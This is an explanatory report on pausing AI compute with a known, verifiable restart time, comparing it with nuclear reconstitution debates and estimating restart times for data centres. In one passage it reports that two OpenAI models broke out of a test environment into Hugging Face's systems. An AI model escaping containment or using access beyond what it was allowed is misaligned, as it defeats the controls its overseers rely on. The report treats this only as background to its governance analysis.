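# Pausing AI capacity with a known and verifiable restart time

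## What a pause with a known restart time means

A pause with a known restart time is an arrangement between rival states or companies in which each switches off some of its AI capacity and knows how long the other would need to switch its own back on. AI capacity means the chips, data centres, power, trained models and staff used to train or run AI. The arrangement is a form of arms control, which the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. Most arms control limits what the parties own, but this form lets them keep what they own and limits how quickly they can use it. Some nuclear strategists proposed something similar, in which states would dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them.

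### Two data centres

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each own one very large data centre, and on an agreed day both switch it off without destroying anything. Suppose also that engineers from each country have already watched the other's staff restart their site from a full shutdown, and that it took thirty days both times. If B's leaders later change their minds, their machines can't do any useful work for thirty days. If A finds out on the fifth day, it has twenty-five days to ask questions, protest, or begin restarting its own site. A would have much less warning if both sites were running, because it might not learn what B had been training until B used the result.

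Even if A gives the order as soon as it finds out, its site still comes back five days after B's, because A also needs thirty days to restart and begins later.

The building holds AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, wired together by the thousand. People in the field call this computing power "compute", while *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the word for the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab runs. To train a model, the chips work through huge amounts of data or practice problems and adjust billions of numbers until the model's output improves. Those numbers, called weights, are for practical purposes the model, because anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. Inference is running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

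Training a large model can take months, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the other records needed to continue. A run that stops can resume from the last checkpoint and lose perhaps a few hours of work. An actor that pauses halfway through a training run will therefore still be about halfway through when it resumes, unless somebody has deleted the checkpoints.

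### What stops and what stays ready

A pause can apply to training or to deployment, the use of trained models. If only training stops, no stronger models appear, but people can still use existing ones to write code and answer customers. If deployment stops as well, that use ends too. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A training pause removes only the second danger.

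A training pause lets customers keep their service, but its restart time could be very short unless something else slows it down. Training and deployment run on the same chips, so operators who may still serve customers can switch the machines to training with mostly a change of software. Continued deployment can also help research. *AI breakout time*, a proposal posted to the forum LessWrong in September 2026, starts from the observation that existing models, including those a company uses only in-house, already speed up the development of their successors. A lab whose researchers keep their best model during the pause can therefore keep preparing for the restart.

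Switched-off capacity also varies in how quickly it can be put to use. Idle capacity exists and works, but nobody is using it, such as racks of good chips with the power off. Ready-to-deploy capacity is a trained model together with the chips to run it, which its owner could put to use at short notice. An actor with idle chips but no trained model of the relevant kind has to complete a whole training run first, while an actor with the weights stored nearby only has to load them.

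In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Unlike deletion, encryption leaves a model that can be restarted. The restart time is presumably however long OpenAI needs to agree to unlock the prototype and find the chips to run it, and no outsider knows how long that is.

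### Restart time and breakout time

Restart time is the time from the decision to resume until the paused capacity works at a stated level. An estimate should specify that level, because a site might have a tenth of its chips answering queries within two days but need a month before it can sustain a training run across all of them. A rival told only "a month" would underestimate what the site could do in the first week.

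Breakout is a secret or sudden return to a forbidden activity to gain an advantage, and breakout time is the time from the start of that return to a specified dangerous or decisive result. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time* applies the idea of a minimum breakout time to AI. It sets the danger line at a model that can do AI research entirely by itself or help somebody carry out a biological attack. It recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years, because estimates in this area are poor and an estimated three years might turn out to be one.

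Restart time is how long an actor needs to get back to where it was when it stopped, and breakout time is how long it needs to reach a dangerous capability. If a country needs thirty days to restart but two years to break out, the thirty days hardly matter. They matter a great deal if it stopped a few weeks short of the dangerous capability. *AI breakout time* gives a reason to worry about the second case, because better models speed up research, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous capability should take less time than the fifth before it. Enriching uranium doesn't speed up in this way, since having half of what a bomb requires does not make the other half quicker to produce.

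Detection delay is the time from the first forbidden step until the other side has evidence it accepts. This includes any time spent disputing the evidence. For example, a satellite may pick up a warm roof on the first day, but the officials who must act on it may spend three weeks arguing over whether the heat came from maintenance. The response window is the time within which a finding must arrive if a response is still to prevent a decisive advantage. Whether monitoring is fast enough depends on the window for the particular pause. A detection delay of a month is well within a window of a year but too long for a window of three weeks.

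### Known and observable

A restart time is known when the side that paused has declared it and the other side has good reason to believe it, ideally from a test. A restart is observable when the other side can see it begin. A pause needs both a known restart time and an observable restart. Suppose A and B have both paused. If A is sure that B needs thirty days to restart but cannot see B's site, A cannot tell whether B will start tomorrow or started four weeks ago. If A has cameras in the building and sees the cooling pumps come on, but doesn't know how long the rest of the restart takes, A must assume the worst and will probably order its own restart at once.

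Some means of observation already exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. According to the paper, states could begin this immediately if they granted physical access. These measures are mainly meant to ensure that declared chips stay where they are.

It is hard to verify how long a restart would take. If B's staff take thirty days in a test, that shows only that they need no more than thirty. They may be able to do it in ten, and B has an obvious motive to work slowly while the visitors are timing it. A long restart time is therefore only as believable as the physical reason for it, such as a part that has to be remade or a stage of work that extra effort cannot speed up. Staff also practise and software improves, so a duration that both sides measured honestly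 in the first year of a pause may be wrong by the third.

### What has to be true for it to work

A pause is stable if neither side would rather leave it, even in a crisis. A known restart time helps, because a government that expects warning of the other side's restart has less reason to fear turning off its own machines. But the same timetable could also make both sides rush to restart, each starting its thirty days because it suspects the other is about to.

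Verifying a restart time requires checking for undeclared sites as well as inspecting declared ones. Even a perfect measurement at one data centre is of little use if a second is running in secret. In an online discussion of Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, one commenter wanted to restrict the spread of AI research and place officials from each country in the other's labs. Another replied that both governments could probably still build covert projects, with more compute and knowledge than outsiders have.

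In the story of A and B, knowing the timetable reduced the reward for moving first to five days. Whether five days is worth having depends on what a running data centre can achieve in that time, and so on how close the two countries were to a decisive result when they stopped. The answer could easily differ between a pause at today's level of AI and one at a much higher level. Gan's paper analyses a version of this problem with a game-theoretic model of a pause between two countries.

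### Why the matter is live

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" (the frontier being the most capable AI at a given time). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI that does the work of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories want the option to slow down and are not calling for a slowdown now. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 4 percent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, including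 nearly 10 percent at Anthropic.

The signatories argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause its own training. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the signatories' statement badly understated the risk of catastrophe. The statement also leaves "pacing" undefined. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, defined it the following week in *How to pace the US frontier*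 as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. A pause with a known restart time would be one tool for that, though the signatories do not mention it.

*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is the most detailed plan for an international slowdown. The same nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, had published it earlier in July. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and put their data centres under inspection. Compute keeps growing while the two governments hold back progress in algorithms. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, they pause frontier development. They restart in 2040, and superintelligence arrives that year instead of in 2030.

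The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and a Semafor columnist thought it read a bit like a fairy tale about world leaders setting politics aside. The plan gives 2040 as the date when the pause should end, but that is different from a restart time, which determines how much warning each side would have if the other changed its mind earlier, for example in 2036.

No agreement reported so far commits anyone to switching off AI capacity. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In September 2026 they added a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, though it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"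 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November they had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Such a channel would be useful in a pause, since a government that saw a rival's site warming up would want to ask why. Later in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

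Limits on development itself seem some way off. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That month his administration signed a voluntary accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On December 3 the parties set dates for carrying it out. The listed milestones include an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and a board review by the end of January 2027, but no pause (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for an international AI safety pact at the G20 summit in Manchester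 in November 2027, but few people know what form it would take (enikos.gr, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting).

Nearly all the writing directly about this kind of pause consists of proposals or models. Plan A is a scenario, and *AI breakout time* is a forum post that its author admits was rushed out before a summit. Gan's figures describe an illustrative case, and Gan says they are not estimates of national capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys existing international agreements because it remains unclear which conditions should decide when limits on AI are relaxed. The closest thing to a real case is OpenAI's self-imposed interruption of its training, which no rival joined.

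## What nuclear strategists concluded about rebuilding times

Since 1946, nuclear strategists have argued over whether rival states could give up their weapons and rely on being able to rebuild them. They call the rebuilding reconstitution, and the time it takes is the nuclear counterpart of a restart time. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) brought most of the arguments together. Christopher Ford had been the US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, and in 2007 he had suggested on the government's behalf that a world without nuclear weapons might need the ability to rebuild them to deter cheating. His 2010 paper mostly lists what could go wrong, although he still thought the idea useful for reducing arsenals.

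### Factories in place of bombs

The idea goes back to the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. A group of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote it for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. They first tried to design an inspection system but soon decided that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for a power station involves much of the same work as making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. Inspection would also take many people, about 300 for a single uranium-separation plant of one type. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the mines and the dangerous plants. Any country that then mined uranium itself would be breaking the rules whatever its reasons, which would give other countries a clear and early warning.

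No international guard could hold the Authority's plants against the host country's army, so the consultants wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among the powers. A country that seized the ones on its own soil would gain little, because its rivals could do the same. The consultants also wanted to keep the stockpiles small and, where practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs, so that a country that seized them would need longer to build a weapon. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that the United States would lose nearly everything that put it ahead once the plan was in full operation. The proposal went to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan and failed there.

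In 1960, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made a more general point about what he called a mobilisation base, the industry and plans that let a country expand its forces quickly. In passages that Ford quotes, Kahn argued that a country with a good mobilisation base can sign a treaty it doesn't wholly trust, because a rival who expects a fast response will see little to gain from cheating. He was thinking of treaties that left both sides heavily armed.

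Jonathan Schell, a writer and disarmament campaigner, extended the argument to the complete abolition of nuclear weapons in his book *The Abolition* (1984). McFarlane (1984), in a review also titled *The Abolition*, explains that the argument starts by measuring the world's distance from annihilation in time. With missiles ready to fire, that distance is moments. If the powers remove the warheads, it grows to the time needed to put them back, and if they dismantle the warheads, it grows to months or years. Schell proposed a treaty that would ban the weapons but let each power maintain a defined level of readiness to make them again, so that, in his phrase, "factory would deter factory". McFarlane found this disappointing because it still relied on deterrence to keep the peace.

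Proposals for how quickly countries should be able to rebuild their nuclear weapons ranged from days to months. In an exchange that The New York Review of Books printed in October 1984, a reader reported that Schell hoped a disarmed country could rearm in about a month. Lord Zuckerman, the British scientist who had reviewed Schell's book, replied that a country that had got rid of all its weapons could not possibly rearm that fast. In 1993, analysts at RAND, a research institute that works for the US military, suggested that the major powers should be able to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, perhaps one or two thousand, within months. In 1997, the political scientist Michael Mazarr proposed "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which states would store warheads, missiles and guidance systems separately and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

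The estimates differ so much mainly because the proposals let states keep different things. Parts on a shelf take days to assemble, while a factory with no parts needs months at best. An AI actor that has stored its model weights differs in much the same way from one that has only idle chips. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, recalls asking in 1976 whether India "had" the bomb and comparing it with Switzerland, which had no real army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He thought a proper answer for any country would be a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and by when.

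### The race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, who had helped define arms control in 1961, agreed that disarmed powers would keep the ability to rearm. He thought this made a disarmed world more dangerous, and had raised the problem in a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament".

Schelling concluded that after nuclear disarmament "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". Suppose two disarmed powers expect a war with each other. Each still has the engineers, designs and laboratories, and has probably hidden some material. Schelling reckoned that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that a government hiding it need fear only a whistle-blower. Neither power can rule out that the other will start building as soon as war looks likely, so both start. One finishes first and briefly has the only nuclear weapons in the world, with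 its rival close behind. It could bomb the rival's rebuilding sites while continuing its own production and demanding surrender, threaten to bomb them unless the rival let inspectors find and shut them, or strike at the rival's leaders. A government could describe any of these as self-defence.

War can start without either government wanting it, because each acts on a reasonable guess about the other, and its preparations confirm the other's guess. Schelling saw the same pattern in the events of summer 1914. In a passage from his book *Arms and Influence*, which appears in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), he described how railways and army reserves made mobilisation both hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. Ford points to Germany's Schlieffen Plan, which required the army to reach its main objectives before Russia finished mobilising. Germany would lose the advantage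 of its faster mobilisation if it waited.

In the example of A and B, B's data centre came back five days before A's. Schelling's worry is what B might do to A's site during those five days.

Schelling very tentatively suggested one possible way out, a crash "rearmament agreement". Both sides would build small arsenals together, under the inspections already in place for disarmament. Such a treaty would have to be ready before the crisis.

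Kahn thought zero was unstable for a different reason. Ten hidden warheads would matter very little if each side openly had a thousand, but they could decide a war if neither side was supposed to have any. A total ban therefore depends on almost perfect compliance, which Kahn thought unlikely, since each side would hide a few weapons for fear that the other had done so. He also thought that if an agreement broke down, a side with a clear lead might persuade itself that attacking would do the world a service by ending the arms race before a balance of terror returned.

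Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, thought that only finished weapons deter, and that factories cannot stop other factories from producing. He also worried about the interval before the victim had rebuilt. An aggressor could seize something limited, such as the city of Hamburg, the usual Cold War example, and then stop. Once the victim had nuclear weapons again, it would have to threaten a nuclear war to get one city back, and the aggressor might well not believe the threat. Experts at the American weapons laboratories similarly told Ford that an attacker could plan a campaign to finish before the victim had rebuilt. This is a problem for any scheme that makes rebuilding times known, because a known time also gives the attacker a deadline to plan around.

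Ford adds that some states would not mind starting a race. A weak country that fears its neighbour's tanks may prefer a world in which everybody has nuclear weapons again to one in which nobody does. The threat that others will rebuild would not deter such a country from rebuilding.

### The replies

Mazarr answered that a rebuilding race need not end in an attack. He thought it highly unlikely that any state would adopt a doctrine of launching its weapons as fast as it reassembled them. Ford saw no basis for this confidence. If the slower side's facilities are open to attack, the faster side has a strong reason to strike them during its brief monopoly, whatever its doctrine was in calmer times. Ford also noted that people who want missiles taken off high alert often argue that states would fire on warning of an attack even if their stated policy was to wait. If they are right, it's hard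 to see why doctrine should be relied on in a rebuilding race.

Bruce Blair, who had spent years studying how the superpowers control their nuclear forces, expected a rebuilding race to begin gradually. Some weapons would return to readiness early and, together with others in protected storage, would act as "ballast" that steadied the rest of the process. Ford called this an astonishing concession. He asked why anyone would take weapons off alert or dismantle them if alert weapons help steady a crisis.

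Ford's objection is strong against eliminating nuclear weapons entirely, but weaker against arrangements that keep some. The RAND analysts had wanted the major powers to keep a small number of weapons and rely on factories for the rest. Those weapons would provide stability from the start, because a violator that raced ahead would still face a rival able to retaliate.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), Alex Bollfrass questioned the value of winning the race to rebuild. He argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that wars end when armies lose. In the American Civil War, the Confederacy fought on after Union forces burned Atlanta and took Richmond, until its armies were surrounded. A few hastily built bombs would therefore gain their owner much less than Schelling supposed, especially if other countries had agreed on a quick conventional response to any violation. Governments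 that understood this would weigh the drawbacks before starting to rebuild, and would be less frightened if a rival started.

Schelling's own essay gives Bollfrass some support, since Schelling counts eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. But those were mostly wars that the nuclear power could accept losing or was winning anyway, and Schelling was asking about a major war between great powers. Bollfrass also assumes that the United States and Russia would be on better terms, since they would not otherwise have disarmed. They might well be on good terms when they signed, but relations could go bad twenty years later, when the factories would still be there.

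In *The Power of Abolition*, a reply to the analysts George Perkovich and James Acton, Schell conceded that if a great power such as Russia broke an abolition agreement, nobody could do anything to stop it except return to nuclear arms. He thought the risk was worth taking because the alternative was a world in which more and more countries acquired the bomb. Ford defends the idea on similar grounds. He argues that the skills and equipment for making nuclear weapons are spreading whatever the nuclear powers decide, so rebuilding races may become a problem even if nobody adopts them as policy.

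### Why the means to rebuild must survive an attack

Nearly everyone in this debate, including Schell in *The Abolition*, agreed that a rebuilding capacity deters only if an enemy cannot destroy it first. Blair also wanted part of the capacity to survive even if verification failed completely and no warning came. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz thought this fairly easy to arrange, since modern tunnelling can put facilities deep underground at many separate sites.

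Ford thought they had underestimated the problem, because a state has to protect a whole chain of activities. He pointed out that an enemy can remove a nuclear missile on a submarine at sea only by finding and sinking the submarine or destroying the missile, and both are very difficult. If the warhead is in a storehouse, the missile in a depot and the submarine at a pier, the enemy can instead attack the workshop where technicians reassemble the warhead, the road to the port, the crane or the pier. Breaking any link stops the process, so the defender has to guard them all. Schelling called these extra targets "disabling points" and regarded them as a perverse kind of dispersal. American planners had spent decades spreading missiles out so that one enemy weapon could destroy no more than one of them, and gathering the warheads into a few central stores would undo that work.

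Inspection makes warhead stores easier to target, because a rival can only be confident that a store is inactive if it knows where the store is. Mazarr accepted that verification and survivability trade off fairly directly, and he wasn't sure the problem had a solution.

Missile defence might give the slower side some protection while it rebuilt. Schell liked the idea because a cheat could send only a small, untested force against a large, fully tested defence. But the cheat may have defences too, and the victim would then need longer to rebuild enough weapons to get through them.

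The physical problem looks at least as bad for an AI pause, because a large data centre is a fixed building that depends on outside power and cooling. Inspectors who can confirm that it is off will also know where it is and how it gets its electricity.

### Unequal speeds

Mazarr thought differences in rebuilding speed were perhaps the most serious difficulty with his own proposal. If one side needs ten days to rebuild and the other needs sixty, the faster side has a monopoly for fifty days even if both start at the same time, and better detection can't remove that gap.

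Countries already differ in how fast they could rebuild. The United States made its warheads once and then monitored and maintained them, whereas Russia kept remanufacturing its own. Acton and two co-authors, cited by Ford, judged that Russia could therefore probably make far more plutonium pits (the cores of warheads' first stages) a year than the United States. Laws and politics matter too. Mazarr worried that a dictatorship might rebuild faster than a democracy, where legislators and campaigners can delay the work.

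Rebuilding times can also get longer without anyone intending it. In 1989, the US government closed its pit factory at Rocky Flats, Colorado, because of environmental contamination, in the middle of a production run for the W-88 warhead. Some years later it needed more W-88 pits and asked the Los Alamos laboratory to make them. Los Alamos had to develop new machining, welding and inspection methods that met modern safety rules. It also cast the metal instead of working it into shape as Rocky Flats had, which slightly changed how the pit performed. The laboratory delivered its first pit in 2003, but that pit did not pass the government's quality review until 2007. One expert told Ford that restarting after ten years had been possible but really hard, and wondered about restarting after twenty or fifty.

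In 2000, officials planning to refurbish another warhead discovered that nobody still knew how to make "Fogbank", a classified material it contained. The government had kept few records of the process, and almost all the people who understood it had retired or left. The new production process was still failing in 2007, when the refurbishment was due to begin. Scientists made acceptable Fogbank in 2008, but at first they reportedly did not know what they had done to fix the problem.

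A state can also deliberately shorten its rebuilding time. Kahn used the turret of the M-60 tank as an example. It was best cast in one piece, but only a few foundries could do that. A turret in several pieces would be slightly worse, but factories almost anywhere could make the parts, so a country preparing for a sudden build-up should choose that design. By the same logic, a disarmed power would redesign its warheads for quick assembly and might make some of the parts in advance. Waltz expected countries to worry incessantly about falling behind in rebuilding time, so each side would compete to shorten its own.

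Ford thought it hardly possible for a treaty to require all parties to be equally slow to rebuild. They would have to compare secret weapon designs, military procedures and even conventional forces, since long-range conventional missiles can delay an enemy's rebuilding. New technology could then upset the balance at any time. If Ford is right, the parties would have to keep measuring their rebuilding times and correcting any differences.

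### The dispute over de-alerting

A similar argument concerns de-alerting, which means changing existing nuclear weapons so that they take longer to launch, for example by storing the warheads away from the missiles. Ford treats rebuilding from zero as an extreme form of de-alerting.

The case for de-alerting starts from the danger of a mistaken launch. Blair (1997) wrote that, years after the Cold War, the United States and Russia could still launch thousands of warheads at each other on a few minutes' notice. He described how a Norwegian rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights set off a false alarm in Russia. Norway had told the Russian authorities about the launch weeks in advance, but the message had gone astray. If Russia's missiles had needed a day to prepare, its leaders could have waited to find out what the rocket was.

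The case against taking nuclear weapons off alert is that in a crisis, each side fears the other will put its weapons back on alert first, so both hurry to do it. Whichever side finishes first may be tempted to fire before the other is ready. Knowing this in advance, each side spends money on re-alerting faster and has a reason to keep a few weapons secretly ready. Schelling did not reject every de-alerting measure, but he complained that advocates had not worked through what each side could do in a crisis, how quickly, and whether the other would see it.

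These arguments are about different dangers. De-alerting reduces the daily risk of a false alarm. The re-alerting race happens only in a serious crisis, but it could make that crisis much worse. Which matters more depends on how often each occurs, and neither camp has good figures for that.

It is also hard to say whether de-alerting should be verified. Schelling noted that strategists had wanted two contradictory things. They wanted any step toward readiness in a crisis to go unnoticed, so that it would not alarm the enemy, but also to be so visible that an enemy who saw nothing could relax. Blair's account of the Cold War gives some support to keeping such steps hidden, since a government can't race against something it hasn't seen. The Soviet Union apparently raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during several crises without American intelligence noticing.

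Verification may not be needed if the only aim is to prevent a launch by mistake. A state whose missiles take a day to prepare is protected from its own false alarms even if no foreign inspector has confirmed the delay. But an unverified delay does not give the other side reliable warning, which is the purpose of a pause with a known restart time.

People also make more mistakes after long periods off alert. Blair expected this of crews who had to fit warheads to missiles in a hurry after years without doing it. In 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew across the United States with nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody knew were aboard, and Air Force investigators blamed a loss of attention to nuclear work since 1991. Regular drills would help, but a drill looks a lot like a real return to alert, and Ford warns that one held at a tense moment could start a race to rearm.

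### Reserve warheads after New START

The United States and Russia already rely on something like reconstitution. In 1994 the Clinton administration decided to cut the number of deployed US warheads but keep many of the removed ones in reserve, in case relations with Russia got worse. The Bush and Obama administrations hoped that a better weapons factory would eventually let the country keep fewer warheads in reserve.

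New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed launchers (missiles and bombers). It also capped each side's total launchers, deployed or not, at 800. This second cap was meant to prevent a breakout, because a country with many spare warheads but few spare launchers can't deploy the warheads quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), how fast either country could now increase its deployed forces depends heavily on the weapon.

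| Force | Possible US addition | Time the US would need | Possible Russian addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Days or weeks for the hundreds stored at bomber bases | Hundreds of weapons |
| Submarines | Realistically 400 to 500 warheads | Many months, as each submarine returns to port | 200 to 300 warheads |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | Longer than the submarines, and probably several years to refill 50 empty silos | About 400 warheads |

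If both sides loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, although the Federation thinks this is very unlikely. Commanders would have less choice about how many warheads to fire from heavily loaded submarines, and live weapons on bombers are more exposed to accidents and terrorists. Neither country has a single rebuilding time. The United States, for example, could add hundreds of bombs in the time it takes to bring one submarine into port and reload it.

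Schelling's race seems much less likely in this case than in a disarmed world. Each side still has well over a thousand deployed warheads, so the one that loads its reserves first gains no monopoly and can't safely attack. The US government reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. As Kahn would have predicted, a small excess made little military difference in such a large arsenal, though the same few warheads would have been an emergency in a world with no nuclear weapons.

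The loss of information may be the more serious problem. Russia stopped exchanging data and notifications when it suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the United States responded in kind. The Federation of American Scientists expects planners in both countries to rely more on worst-case assumptions and to build accordingly. This can happen even if the reserves haven't changed, because American officials who can't tell whether Russia is loading its missiles will be inclined to plan as though it is.

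### What makes a rebuilding time stabilising

No two rivals have dismantled their nuclear arsenals and kept the factories, so both camps rely on reasoning and on partial comparisons such as the outbreak of war in 1914. They disagree more about whether anyone could achieve stability than about what it would require.

The rivals need similar rebuilding speeds. Otherwise the slower one has to fear a race even if it learns of the other's restart immediately, which gives it a reason to begin early or keep something hidden. Rebuilding should also take much longer than noticing a restart and responding to it. Lilienthal's consultants asked for danger signals early enough for other nations to act, and the one-year breakout target in the Iran deal followed the same principle. Such signals are of little use if governments ignore them, and the weapons inspector David Kay thought governments would be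 tempted to do so when the consequences of a violation were severe.

The means to rebuild must be hard to destroy or disable. Otherwise, even if both sides can rebuild equally fast, the side that moves first can stop the other from finishing. This condition conflicts with early detection, because the inspectors who provide the warning also learn where the vulnerable points are.

Finally, being first to rebuild must bring little advantage. Schelling and Bollfrass disagreed most on this point, and it affects how strict the other conditions have to be. If a week's lead is decisive, even small differences in speed or delays in detection are intolerable, but a pause can survive much larger ones if that lead gains almost nothing. With nuclear weapons, both sides can reduce the value of a lead by keeping some finished weapons. It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for AI, where the side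 that is ahead can use its lead to get further ahead.

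## Choosing what to switch off and how slowly it can return

Nuclear strategists wanted rebuilding to take much longer than noticing it. The owner of a data centre can largely control how long a restart takes by choosing what to switch off. A stopped program can be running again within minutes, while a site that has shredded its chips may need six months or more. A slower return gives the rival more warning but costs the owner more.

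### From stopped jobs to destroyed chips

The table below lists eight depths of pause, roughly from the fastest return to the slowest. The restart times apply if the rest of the site stays in working order and the owner has no spare of whatever was given up. Only the first restart time was measured directly.

| What the owner does | What it must do to return | Likely restart time | What an outsider could see | What the owner loses |
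|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops jobs in software | Start the jobs again | Minutes (measured) | Very little, since other jobs can use the chips | Work done since the last checkpoint |
| Saves a checkpoint and unloads the model | Load the files back onto the chips | Minutes to hours (estimate) | Very little | Use of that model |
| Locks the chips or the model | Get a new licence or key, or break the lock | Hours to weeks, depending on who holds the key (estimate) | The key holder knows whether it has issued a key | Some control over its own machines |
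| Powers the site down | Restore power and cooling, then replace failed parts | Days to weeks (estimate) | A fall in heat and power use | Revenue, and parts that fail on restart |
| Removes network links between chips | Refit and test cables and switches | Weeks (estimate) | Missing equipment, but only from inside | Large training runs |
| Seals the chips in storage | Move, refit and test them | One to several months (estimate) | Seals and a count of the chips | All use of the chips while they age |
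| Deletes the weights | Train the model again | Weeks to months (calculated from a 2024 model) | Nothing that rules out a hidden copy | The cost of the training run |
| Destroys the chips | Buy, fit and test new ones | Six months or more in a standing building, about two years for a new site (estimates) | The destruction itself | Most of what the site cost |

Recovery from a stopped job is well documented because large training runs often break down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on up to 16,384 chips. The run stopped 466 times, mostly without warning, but spent more than 90 percent of the period on useful training. Even if the stops caused all the lost time, each accounted for less than seventeen minutes on average. The machines stayed powered and the staff stayed on duty, so this figure applies only to the shallowest kind of pause.

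Loading a finished model mostly means copying a large file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A storage system that delivers ten gigabytes a second could load one copy in under two minutes. Loading copies across a whole site would take longer, and the operators would also have to restart the software that distributes users' requests among the copies, so a few hours seems a reasonable guess for restoring full service.

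The estimate for a site without power is much rougher. Operators have to restore electricity in stages, check the cooling pipes for leaks, restart the network and test the machines, some of which will have failed while cooling down or warming up. This work would not obviously take a month if spare parts are at hand, so the thirty days in the example of A and B would be rather long for an owner that had only turned off the power.

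Refilling an empty data centre with chips takes much less time than building one. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a new site takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. The chips typically arrive at the end of construction, so an owner that destroys its chips but keeps the powered building keeps the part that takes longest to replace. Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's data centre in Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December. This suggests that refilling a large site takes roughly six months, if someone will sell the owner new chips. Chips in sealed storage nearby could return sooner, since nobody would have to make them first.

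Deleting a model's weights may cause a shorter delay than putting the chips in storage. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours. That is about 78 days on 16,384 chips, or 13 days on 100,000 of the same chips if the larger cluster were equally efficient. Current frontier models need far more computing than that one did, but an owner that deletes a model and keeps its chips, data and training methods can retrain it faster as its data centres grow. It can also skip the experiments that failed the first time.

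The owner will prefer the shallower pauses in the table. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a 100-megawatt data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. In their model, opening such a site a year late costs only about $550 million over its life, because much of the revenue is delayed rather than lost, and the owner often hasn't yet paid for the chips. Pausing a working site is worse for the owner, who has already bought chips that will go out of date while they sit idle. A long restart also costs the owner money after both sides have agreed to resume, because the site earns no revenue while it is being refitted.

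### Locks on chips and models

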